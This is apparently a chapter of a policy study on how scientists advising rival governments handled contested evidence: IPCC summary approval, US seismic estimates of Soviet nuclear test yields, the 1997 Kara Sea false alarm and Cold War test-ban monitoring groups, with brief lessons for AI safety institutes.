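By then the passage on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words to 275. It gave a budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming from carbon dioxide below 2°C, and about 790 billion after allowing for other gases. If the objectors were responsible for the second figure, it hardly helped them, because it made the budget smaller.

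Under these two conditions, any government can block a true sentence by withholding agreement, but it can't easily insert a false one, because the authors can show that the underlying chapter doesn't support it. In the terms of the two-level game, each sentence must fall within all 195 governments' win-sets. We should therefore expect approval to cause omissions and hedging more often than outright errors.

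### Editing the chapters afterwards

Governments accept the chapters after approving the summary. They approved the 2014 impacts summary almost a day late and accepted the full report, which *IPCC approves summary for policymakers, reserves on full scientific report on adaptation* (Chiew, 2014) described as "not approved in detail". Authors still had to edit the chapters to match changes in the summary. Apart from minor corrections, current rules allow only the edits needed for consistency, which must be identified in writing (IPCC, 2024).

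The rules were less clear in November 1995, when delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical-science summary of the second assessment. The American climate scientist Benjamin Santer led Chapter 8, which covered whether people were already changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the chapter's conclusion, and after long argument the delegates settled on the phrase "discernible human influence on global climate". Santer then revised the chapter in response to comments from before and during the meeting. He removed its concluding summary and some cautious sentences, including a statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

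In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the panel in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Santer and about forty colleagues replied that he had followed the panel's procedures and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, who examined the affair in *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy* (2001), also concluded that he had kept to the rules, though they found that the rules did not clearly specify when a text became final. Schneider had worked on IPCC reports, so sceptics were unlikely to trust his judgement. The planet's continued warming is better evidence, as are later assessments that attributed the warming to people with growing confidence.

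So chapter 8 was right, but the affair damaged its credibility anyway, at least among American opponents of climate policy. Readers could not easily tell a scientific correction from a political one. An honest institute has the same problem if ratifiers suspect it of capture. The panel now publishes the drafts, the review comments and the responses to them after it accepts a report, so a suspicious reader can check who asked in writing for which changes. The approval sessions remain closed to nearly all of the press.

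### What governments take out

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew longer, by 17% to 53%. Some became easier to read and some harder. They also classified 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary. Authors made two-thirds of these before the approval session, mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 revisions made during the session had more to do with policy relevance and extra examples.

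That is reassuring, but Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the volume in question. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* he calls the approval process "a little jewel". The classification also does not record the direction of a change, so softening a warning and sharpening it could both count as adjusting its "emphasis".

The same study's word counts for sensitive passages, all from the 2013–14 summaries, are harder to argue with:

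| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change (synthesis) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

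Most contested passages got longer, as delegates and authors added qualifications and explanations until everyone accepted the text. When they still couldn't agree, they removed material. The passages that shrank most were about states' obligations to one another, which are what diplomats negotiate over.

The best-known example is the 2014 mitigation summary, approved in Berlin. Governments removed three whole figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or income group. Negotiators were then working towards the Paris Agreement, and the 1992 climate convention had divided countries into developed and developing. Figures by income group drew attention to the fast-growing emissions of countries such as China, which the convention counts as developing.

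David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who helped write the report, criticised the loss in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), an article in *Science*. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, replied in *Political implications of data presentation* that a way of grouping countries is not neutral. They have a point, because although the emissions data were sound, charts by income group, by emissions per person and by total emissions since 1850 would each make a different country look most to blame. But that doesn't mean policymakers were better off with no chart. The material remained publicly available in the longer report, though few ministers would have looked for it there.

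The box on dangerous climate change was part of the 2014 synthesis summary, which governments approved in Copenhagen. Kari De Pryck studied the drafting of that summary in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021) and describes its consensus as built jointly by experts and governments through negotiation over words. The outcome could have been different, since delegates had approved a similar box in the impacts summary earlier that year, and that box had grown from 445 words to 593. Mach and colleagues suggest that the mood of a session and the skill of its chairs affect the result. The practice continued after 2014. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the states that weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis, and Saudi Arabia blocked wording on fossil fuels that Finland wanted.

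Scientists themselves, and not only the governments that approve the summaries, may make the IPCC too cautious. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had tended to predict too little change, in sea level for example. They attributed this to scientists' habits of restraint and fear of seeming alarmist. If they are right, some of the understatement is already in the chapters before any delegate sees a draft, so a mild summary is weak evidence of political interference unless the draft was stronger.

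Chapters can also err towards alarm. The 2007 impacts volume included a badly wrong claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in a chapter that governments had accepted without line-by-line discussion, and it never reached the summary. Questions from Indian and Nepalese delegates might have caught the error.

### Whether approval binds anyone

Defenders of the process argue that governments which have approved a finding word by word can't disown it later. This argument has some merit. Saudi Arabia and an island state threatened by rising seas have opposing interests, so a sentence that both have accepted is more persuasive than one from either alone.

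The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming tested the argument. Governments approved its summary in Songdo, South Korea, in October 2018, after disputes over equity and gaps in knowledge (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*). The United States let the text pass but refused to endorse the findings. That December, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, so negotiators dropped the paragraph. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" without committing countries to anything.

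This seems to count against the theory, since approving the summary in October did not lead the four states to welcome it in December. But in Glasgow three years later, all four joined a consensus that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% between 2010 and 2030, a figure taken from that summary. The United States had changed presidents by then, which may explain its conduct but not that of the other three. The figure was therefore credible by the test of whether rivals use a finding in their own agreements.

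The IPCC's fifth assessment helped inform the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, according to Keating (2026) in *Q&A*, though her source is Climate Analytics, a group that has long supported small island states. The Agreement contains no carbon budget, even though every government had approved one two years earlier. Approving a number seems to stop states from contesting it, but not to oblige them to act on it.

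It is also hard to know whether negotiators would have used the same numbers if governments had not approved them. Scientists assess the ozone layer for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, and governments do not edit their summaries line by line. The treaty has still succeeded, which shows that governments can act on science they did not help word, although its task was easier because substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap.

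The findings a government approves may not spread far beyond its own delegation. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British legislators thought the world had longer to peak its emissions than it does. Their government had approved the relevant summary, but that approval can't sway the legislators who ratify agreements if they haven't absorbed the findings.

Government approval adds little to what rival states know about the climate, because the panel reviews literature that is mostly public. Delegates do learn which sentences each government can't accept, which is useful in negotiations. The panel contributes more to information sharing through one of its task forces, which writes common guidelines for counting national greenhouse gas emissions so that states can compare their reports. As the cheap-talk model would suggest, rivals find it easier to share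 a method than a conclusion. States still have to submit their emissions figures, which the United States did not do in 2025.

### The seventh assessment

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international organisations. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC among them. The panel has no formal exit procedure, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal shows that the United States had largely stopped participating before the order. In March 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988, and it missed another that October. It paid nothing in 2025, after providing around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

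Still, 55 authors from American institutions are working on the seventh assessment. They were nominated through other channels, and charities pay for some of their travel. For now, the US government has given up its say over the summaries, while American scientists continue to write the chapters. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks approval builds commitment, because Washington had taken part in approving every previous assessment.

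Those who stayed have been unable to agree on a timetable. The Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress, ends in late 2028, and many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes by then. India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China have resisted. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a decision.

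Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, summarises the case for a slower schedule: more rigour, a lighter review burden and wider participation. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds the complaint that fitting reports to the stocktake would itself politicise the science, and lists the four schedules under discussion. The two fastest would deliver all three volumes between April and October 2028, while the slowest would delay the mitigation volume until July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so only the physical-science volume would be published before then, even under the fastest schedules.

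Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, after Skea's deadline. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical-science volume, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" and said work would continue under very difficult conditions.

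A small delegation may ask for a delay because it needs more time to review thousands of pages, while an oil exporter may ask for the same delay so that the mitigation volume arrives after the negotiations it was meant to inform. Outsiders can't tell from the request alone which reason applies. In either case, governments can delay the chapters without disputing their content.

### What an AI institute could copy

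The IPCC's division of labour is worth copying. Testers at an AI safety institute could write and sign the full technical report, and the ministry could negotiate over only a short summary. The testers would be present and could refuse any sentence that their results don't support. Readers could then compare the two texts. The disputes of 1995 and 2026 suggest that the institute should also list any later changes to the technical report, and fix the publication date and the budget before anybody knows the results.

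This would work less well for AI models than for the climate. Anyone who doubts an IPCC chapter can look up the articles it cites, but if an institute has to keep its technical report secret, the public sees only the part that politicians edited. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research, is more like the IPCC in this respect than any institute's test is.

The IPCC's summaries must satisfy delegates who want different things, whereas a national institute's summary would face pressure from only one government. Including a rival government's officials would restore some balance, but it would also give them a veto. The process could also be too slow, since an IPCC volume takes years and developers may replace an AI model within months.

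The biggest difference between the IPCC and an AI safety institute is that the IPCC doesn't test products. It came closest to comparing states in its 2014 figures on emissions by country group, which governments removed from the summary. An institute that tests a rival state's models makes such comparisons in every report.

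## American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests, 1974–1997

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would keep to the limit in the meantime. American agencies estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the country, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration used these estimates to accuse Moscow of probable cheating. The estimates were too high, largely because the rock deep under Nevada is hotter than that under Kazakhstan.

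The analysts who made the estimates worked for the government that was negotiating with Moscow, though they took no part in the negotiations. Government officials used the estimates to make diplomatic accusations. An AI safety institute that tests a rival's models is in much the same position.

### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass through the body of the Earth, and instruments can detect them thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the recording into a magnitude. The formula in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, is

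mb = log(A/T) + B,

where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so for waves with the same cycle an extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much movement.

To get from magnitude to yield (the energy the explosion released), seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know and fit a line. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests and of some French ones in the Sahara. The Soviet Union had announced very few of its own. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give separate lines for the main American and Soviet test sites, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

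Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The treaty allowed Soviet tests of up to 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the Semipalatinsk line gives a test of that size a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who had only the Nevada line would solve 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, get log Y = 2.67, and report a yield of about 465 kilotons. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a slightly different Nevada line, by which the same magnitude means a yield of about 370 kilotons. On either Nevada line, a legal test would appear to be more than twice the limit.

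The same bomb in Nevada would have registered only 5.68. That gap of 0.4 means the waves from Kazakhstan were about two and a half times as large. The error in the estimated yield is larger, a factor of three, because doubling a bomb's yield makes its waves only about 75% larger.

Geology explains the gap. The Nevada test site lies in a young, active region, and the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits them strongly. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States support this explanation. So do surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot rock. When explosions at the two sites produced equally strong surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes from Nevada were 0.3 to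 0.4 lower.

To account for the geology, analysts could subtract a "bias correction" from the magnitude of each Soviet test before using the Nevada line. The published formulas show how much the yield estimates depended on the size of this correction.

| Bias correction | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 465 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 350 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 200 kilotons |
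| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

Two competent seismologists who differed by 0.2 could therefore disagree about whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. AI testers could make a similar mistake, for instance if CAISI developed its prompts on American models and then used them unchanged on Chinese ones. Unlike the seismic error, that would probably make the Chinese models look weaker than they were.

### How an estimate became an accusation

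The American government knew about regional bias by 1977, when Jack Evernden, a government seismologist, wrote a report on it for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That year, according to *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Carter administration introduced a correction, and tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then counted as legal. Heritage thought Carter had explained the violations away to avoid confronting Moscow.

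Then the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan got bigger. In *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson (1982) reported that the secret change of method had in effect doubled the permitted size of a test, and that intelligence experts suspected someone had leaked the change to the Kremlin. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions two more ordinary explanations. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their large tests there from their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

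Panels of outside experts, commissioned by the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, advised the government to increase the correction. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests at all. The CIA adopted the new method anyway in January 1986, which lowered the estimates by about 20% (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*).

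The government classified its formulas, but they can be roughly reconstructed from the Nevada line. Halving an estimate takes a correction of about 0.24, and cutting it by a further 20% takes another 0.08. The total, 0.32, is close to the 0.35 that Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, was using by then. The official method therefore seems to have moved close to the academic one about a decade after Evernden's report. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, complain of "more than ten years of wrangling".

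The CIA moved first, even though its director, William Casey, was as hawkish as anyone at the Pentagon. Gordon attributes this to the agency serving several departments and, increasingly, Congress, so that no single customer could put much pressure on it. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote solely for the Pentagon. This fits the theory that an adviser with several audiences has less room to exaggerate, but it is one case, and the CIA had other reasons to listen to the seismologists, including that they were right.

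In March 1987, fourteen months after the CIA adopted the new method, President Reagan sent Congress a report that still found that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Some tests were still estimated at more than 150 kilotons, but it was unclear whether those estimates were evidence of a violation.

### What the critics found

*The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) concluded that the United States had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that Moscow was complying with the treaty. Sykes and his colleagues also recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone, with a correction of 0.35, they got yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface waves, which were available for two of the six, lowered the average to 150. *Yields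 of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Marsh and Evernden, 1987) attributed the claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account properly for geology.

The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view in May 1988. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The office also reported that about the same number of American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts applied the same method to them, although nobody in Washington thought the United States had been cheating. When a country tests up to a limit, it will seem to exceed it about half the time, because the errors fall on both sides of the true value.

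This comparison seems the obvious first check, and it was easy to make because the United States knew its own yields. Yet the public charge against Moscow did not rest on it. The two governments had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers can't predict yields exactly. The Office compared this to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket a driver whose speed reads 58.7 on the radar, and by that standard it would take a reading of 180 or 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred.

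Sykes sat on the report's advisory panel and supplied some of its figures, which could be a reason to doubt it. But the panel also included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and staff from the nuclear weapons laboratories. One of these, Lawrence Livermore, was among the first to study the whole pattern of Soviet tests statistically. Milo Nordyke, who led its verification programme, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 1987 that the pattern was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had little to gain from making test limits look enforceable, so a senator unsure whom to believe should have given its view more weight than that of an academic who favoured arms control.

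### The case for the officials

The officials who doubted the estimates had some technical grounds. In 1987 the Pentagon put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. Robert Barker, who led the American side in talks on nuclear testing, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300.

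The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or below. The chance that two such tests would both register that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. A country that cheated would also risk an error in the other direction, which could make a 300-kiloton test look like 450 kilotons.

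That reasoning works only if the errors are independent from one test to the next, but a wrong bias correction would affect every test in the same direction. If the Americans subtracted 0.24 too much, every 300-kiloton explosion would look like 150. The Office acknowledged that such an error could let the Soviets cheat if they knew about it. A larger correction would make all Soviet tests look smaller, and in 1986 the evidence for one was mostly indirect, so anyone asked to approve it could reasonably want a measurement from the site itself.

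Missing a violation might also do more harm than making a false accusation. A government that thinks it would do ten times as much harm should act on any probability of cheating above 1 in 11, or about 9%. This is a good argument for demanding inspections, but it doesn't justify telling Congress that a violation is *likely*, which is a claim about the evidence and should not depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

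In 1986 the administration was also defending its position that the country would need to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. That August the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviets stopped theirs too. It dropped the measure only when the administration agreed to resubmit the 1974 treaty to the Senate. A finding that Moscow was probably breaking the existing limit was therefore useful to the administration at home as well as abroad.

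Still, the original error had an innocent cause. American seismologists calibrated their line in Nevada because that was where they had data. Carter's correction was also convenient, as Heritage noticed, because he wanted a complete test ban, but later evidence supported the correction and suggested that it had been too small. Politics better explains how long the rest of the error lasted than how it began.

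Verification standards also became stricter. In 1974 American officials had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, a new method that required American equipment at Soviet test sites. Seismologists thought they could already achieve about 1.5 or 1.6 by combining different kinds of waves, and that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would improve this to 1.3. The unratified treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after it took effect. The Senate was therefore delaying ratification partly because it lacked data that the treaty would have supplied, although many experts doubted the value of Soviet figures that nobody could check.

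### Each side measures the other's bomb

In 1987, at the request of both governments, senior specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats break this deadlock. According to *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they decided to compare the methods in an experiment. The foreign ministers announced the plan that December, teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and the two governments signed a detailed agreement that May. The agreement is one of the founding documents collected in the center's *Joint Verification Experiment*.

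Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would each set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, and scientists from both countries would measure the yield there and discuss the results. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, as President Reagan announced in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The second took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

For CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Larger explosions produce faster shock waves, so analysts who know the properties of the surrounding rock can calculate the yield without relying on what happens to P waves in the mantle. This made the method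 valuable for calibration, because seismologists could compare a reliable yield for a Soviet test with the seismic magnitude of the same explosion and work out the bias directly.

Later seismic analysis put the Semipalatinsk explosion at about 112 kilotons. In a second statement, also held by the Reagan Library, Reagan said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, had recommended using CORRTEX only to calibrate the site, because seismic methods would then work nearly as well without foreigners at every large test.

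The verification protocols that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990 reflected both views. They allowed each side to inspect the other's test site for tests above 35 kilotons, and to measure shock waves there and use seismic stations inside the other's territory for tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force in December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

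Just before the vote, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reassessed the old accusation of "likely" Soviet violations. Better knowledge of Soviet geology, new analytical methods and calibration against on-site measurements had all lowered the estimated yields of past tests. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or committed a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military reason, and it thought this remaining doubt had justified negotiating stricter verification. The officials had been right to want better measurements, but the "likely" violations had mostly resulted from the way yields were estimated.

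Moscow had reason to be confident of the result. In July 1987 it had proposed that American scientists calibrate its test site, which would have been a considerable risk if it had been cheating, because calibration would also expose its past tests. Soviet scientists later published yields for some of their explosions, and Ringdal (1989) used them to check seismic estimates from Norway. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a new magnitude line for Semipalatinsk fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. The two rivals were sharing information they had lacked about each other for decades.

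The experiment is also the best argument for letting government experts work with diplomats. Sykes and Evernden had been right about the bias for years, but neither could have put a cable down a Soviet borehole. The weapons scientists could, because their governments trusted them with secrets and had sent them to Geneva to reach a deal. Although independent scientists corrected the number, the weapons scientists' evidence settled the matter for the Senate.

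### A false alarm in the Kara Sea

In September 1996 the United States and Russia signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The following summer, American satellites photographed Russian crews lowering equipment into the ground at Novaya Zemlya. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 nearby.

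Within about an hour, computers at a prototype international data centre in Virginia located the event under the Kara Sea. The CIA nevertheless issued a classified alert on 18 August saying that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that a committee of specialists from several agencies had discarded readings from Russia and Sweden because the instruments were not properly calibrated. The committee judged that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this qualification and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old Russian nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered a protest.

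Russia's atomic energy minister said on 28 August that the suspected nuclear test had been "an ordinary earthquake" under the Kara Sea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). He was right, but Washington had little reason to take his word for it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reported that a Russian spokesman had suggested the accusation was connected to the Senate's coming debate on the test ban.

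The mistaken suspicion of a Russian test in 1997 ran against the administration's diplomatic interest. President Clinton wanted the test ban treaty and sent it to the Senate on 23 September, and the suspected test gave opponents a new argument that nobody could verify compliance. The error more likely arose because activity at the site had led analysts to expect a test. A Pentagon official described the intelligence agencies as "leaning forward and spring-loaded" to find one.

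Outsiders could check this claim much faster than the old yield estimates, because many seismic stations publish their data. Richards and Kim used recordings from KEV, a station in northern Finland that had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Explosions produce strong P waves relative to S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. In the new recording, the P waves were relatively weak, as in earthquakes. The gap between the P and S waves was also about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test, so the source had to be farther from KEV than the test site was. A small aftershock followed four hours later. By September, experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada largely agreed that the event was an earthquake, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

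The government took longer. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore, and by early September the CIA's committee had accepted this in a classified report. But when the data centre's director was due to present its analysis publicly that month, Pentagon officials objected and the organisers cancelled the talk. The United States took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, as Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted. That is a long time to identify an earthquake, though the argument over Semipalatinsk lasted much longer.

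The CIA's director had asked four outside experts to review the affair. One was Eugene Herrin, who had chaired the military's main seismological advisory panel for fifteen years. In October he told Smith that the event was not ambiguous: "It's an earthquake." In its public summary of the four experts' findings, released on 4 November, the CIA said the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not say with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

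## Scientists from rival states designing test-ban monitoring, 1958–1996

The data centre in Virginia that located the Kara Sea earthquake within about an hour came out of two decades of work by government scientists from both sides of the Cold War. An earlier group, which tried to design a monitoring system in 1958, agreed on a report in under eight weeks, but within five months the governments were quarrelling over its numbers. The second group, founded in 1976, lasted twenty years, and most of its design ended up in a treaty. Governments chose the scientists in both groups, so all of them had something like a dual role.

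### Seven weeks in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study how to detect violations of a possible ban on nuclear tests, leaving governments to decide whether to have one. Western delegates arrived in a mood of "no nonsense, no politics and not much hope", according to TIME's *Conferences*. Just before the start, the Soviet Union threatened to boycott the meeting unless the United States first agreed to its terms. Eight countries took part, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published by the CIA, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, with one Western team facing four Eastern delegations.

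The experts agreed easily about tests in the air, on the surface or under water, which produce sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris that instruments can detect from far away. Underground tests were harder to agree about. If the bomb is deep enough to trap the debris, distant instruments can detect only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

They also had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, and even that data was disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs and opposed a ban, had announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. After seismologists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, notes that the Alaskan instrument recorded numerous signals of about the same size that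 day, so the corrected figure may not have been much better than the original.

All the delegations accepted the final report, which proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gives the spacing as 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres. In the British version of the plan, each land post would have an array of about ten seismometers. The experts expected the network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would visit the sites of those it could not identify.

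The report put the number of these unidentified earthquakes at 20 to 100 a year. Console attributes the lower figure to the Soviet side and the higher one to the Americans, so the range the experts agreed on reflected both governments' positions rather than ordinary scientific uncertainty. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimates that each inspection could mean foreigners searching 100 to 200 square kilometres of land. Moscow feared spying and wanted as few inspections as possible.

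### New data, bad timing

That autumn the United States exploded several more bombs under Nevada, and the seismic waves were weaker than the experts had expected from Rainier. The new recordings also cast doubt on their main method of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be away from the source, whereas an earthquake pushes some stations and pulls others. With weak signals, the first movement was often too small to read.

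A panel of American seismologists concluded that the findings on underground tests needed substantial revision, and the White House published the panel's conclusion on 5 January 1959. The estimated size of the smallest explosion that the network could reliably identify rose from 5 kilotons to about 20.

By then diplomats had been negotiating a treaty for two months, starting from the experts' report. For most of the year Soviet delegates refused to discuss the new data, which they saw as an attempt to reopen the bargain and demand more inspections. Scientists from both sides reviewed the data in November and December 1959 but could not agree on a joint report on underground tests. The Soviet experts accused the Americans of distorting the evidence, and President Eisenhower complained that politics was guiding the Soviet experts. The talks had begun on 31 October 1958 and ended in January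 1962 without a treaty (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests*, 1970).

The Americans were right that the signals were weaker. But Moscow was in much the same position as state B in the data-exchange example when an alarming report follows a tentative deal. The United States had set off the explosions, owned the recordings and employed the panel, and the correction supported its demand for more inspections. A Soviet delegate could not check any of this independently.

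Both sides may also have underestimated the network they were arguing about. Nobody built it, but Console, comparing it with later networks, thinks it could have detected seismic events worldwide down to about magnitude 3. A 1-kiloton explosion in hard rock registers about magnitude 4. But detecting an event is easier than identifying it as an explosion, so this estimate doesn't show that the inspections were unnecessary.

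In 1963 the three nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The experts' agreement was useful where it had held. Richards and Zavales argue in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete ban had all become apparent by then. If so, the next group faced the same kinds of problems, though it had better instruments and a different way of working.

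### A smaller question

Seismologists continued to meet occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After a session in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. The conference set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The Soviet Union did not attend the first session but had joined by the time the Group delivered its first report in March 1978.

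The Group's job was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data, and the centres for processing it. The Group did not have to decide whether a test ban was verifiable. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that "for political reasons" its work covered only seismic methods.

The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of measurements, such as a signal's arrival time and size. Level II was mainly the recording itself, which a station would send only on request. The data centres would use the measurements to work out where and when each event happened. They would also pass on measurements that help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but, as the Group's secretary explained, "without interpretation" (Ringdal (1987), in *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear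 Test Ban*). Each government would decide for itself whether an event was a bomb.

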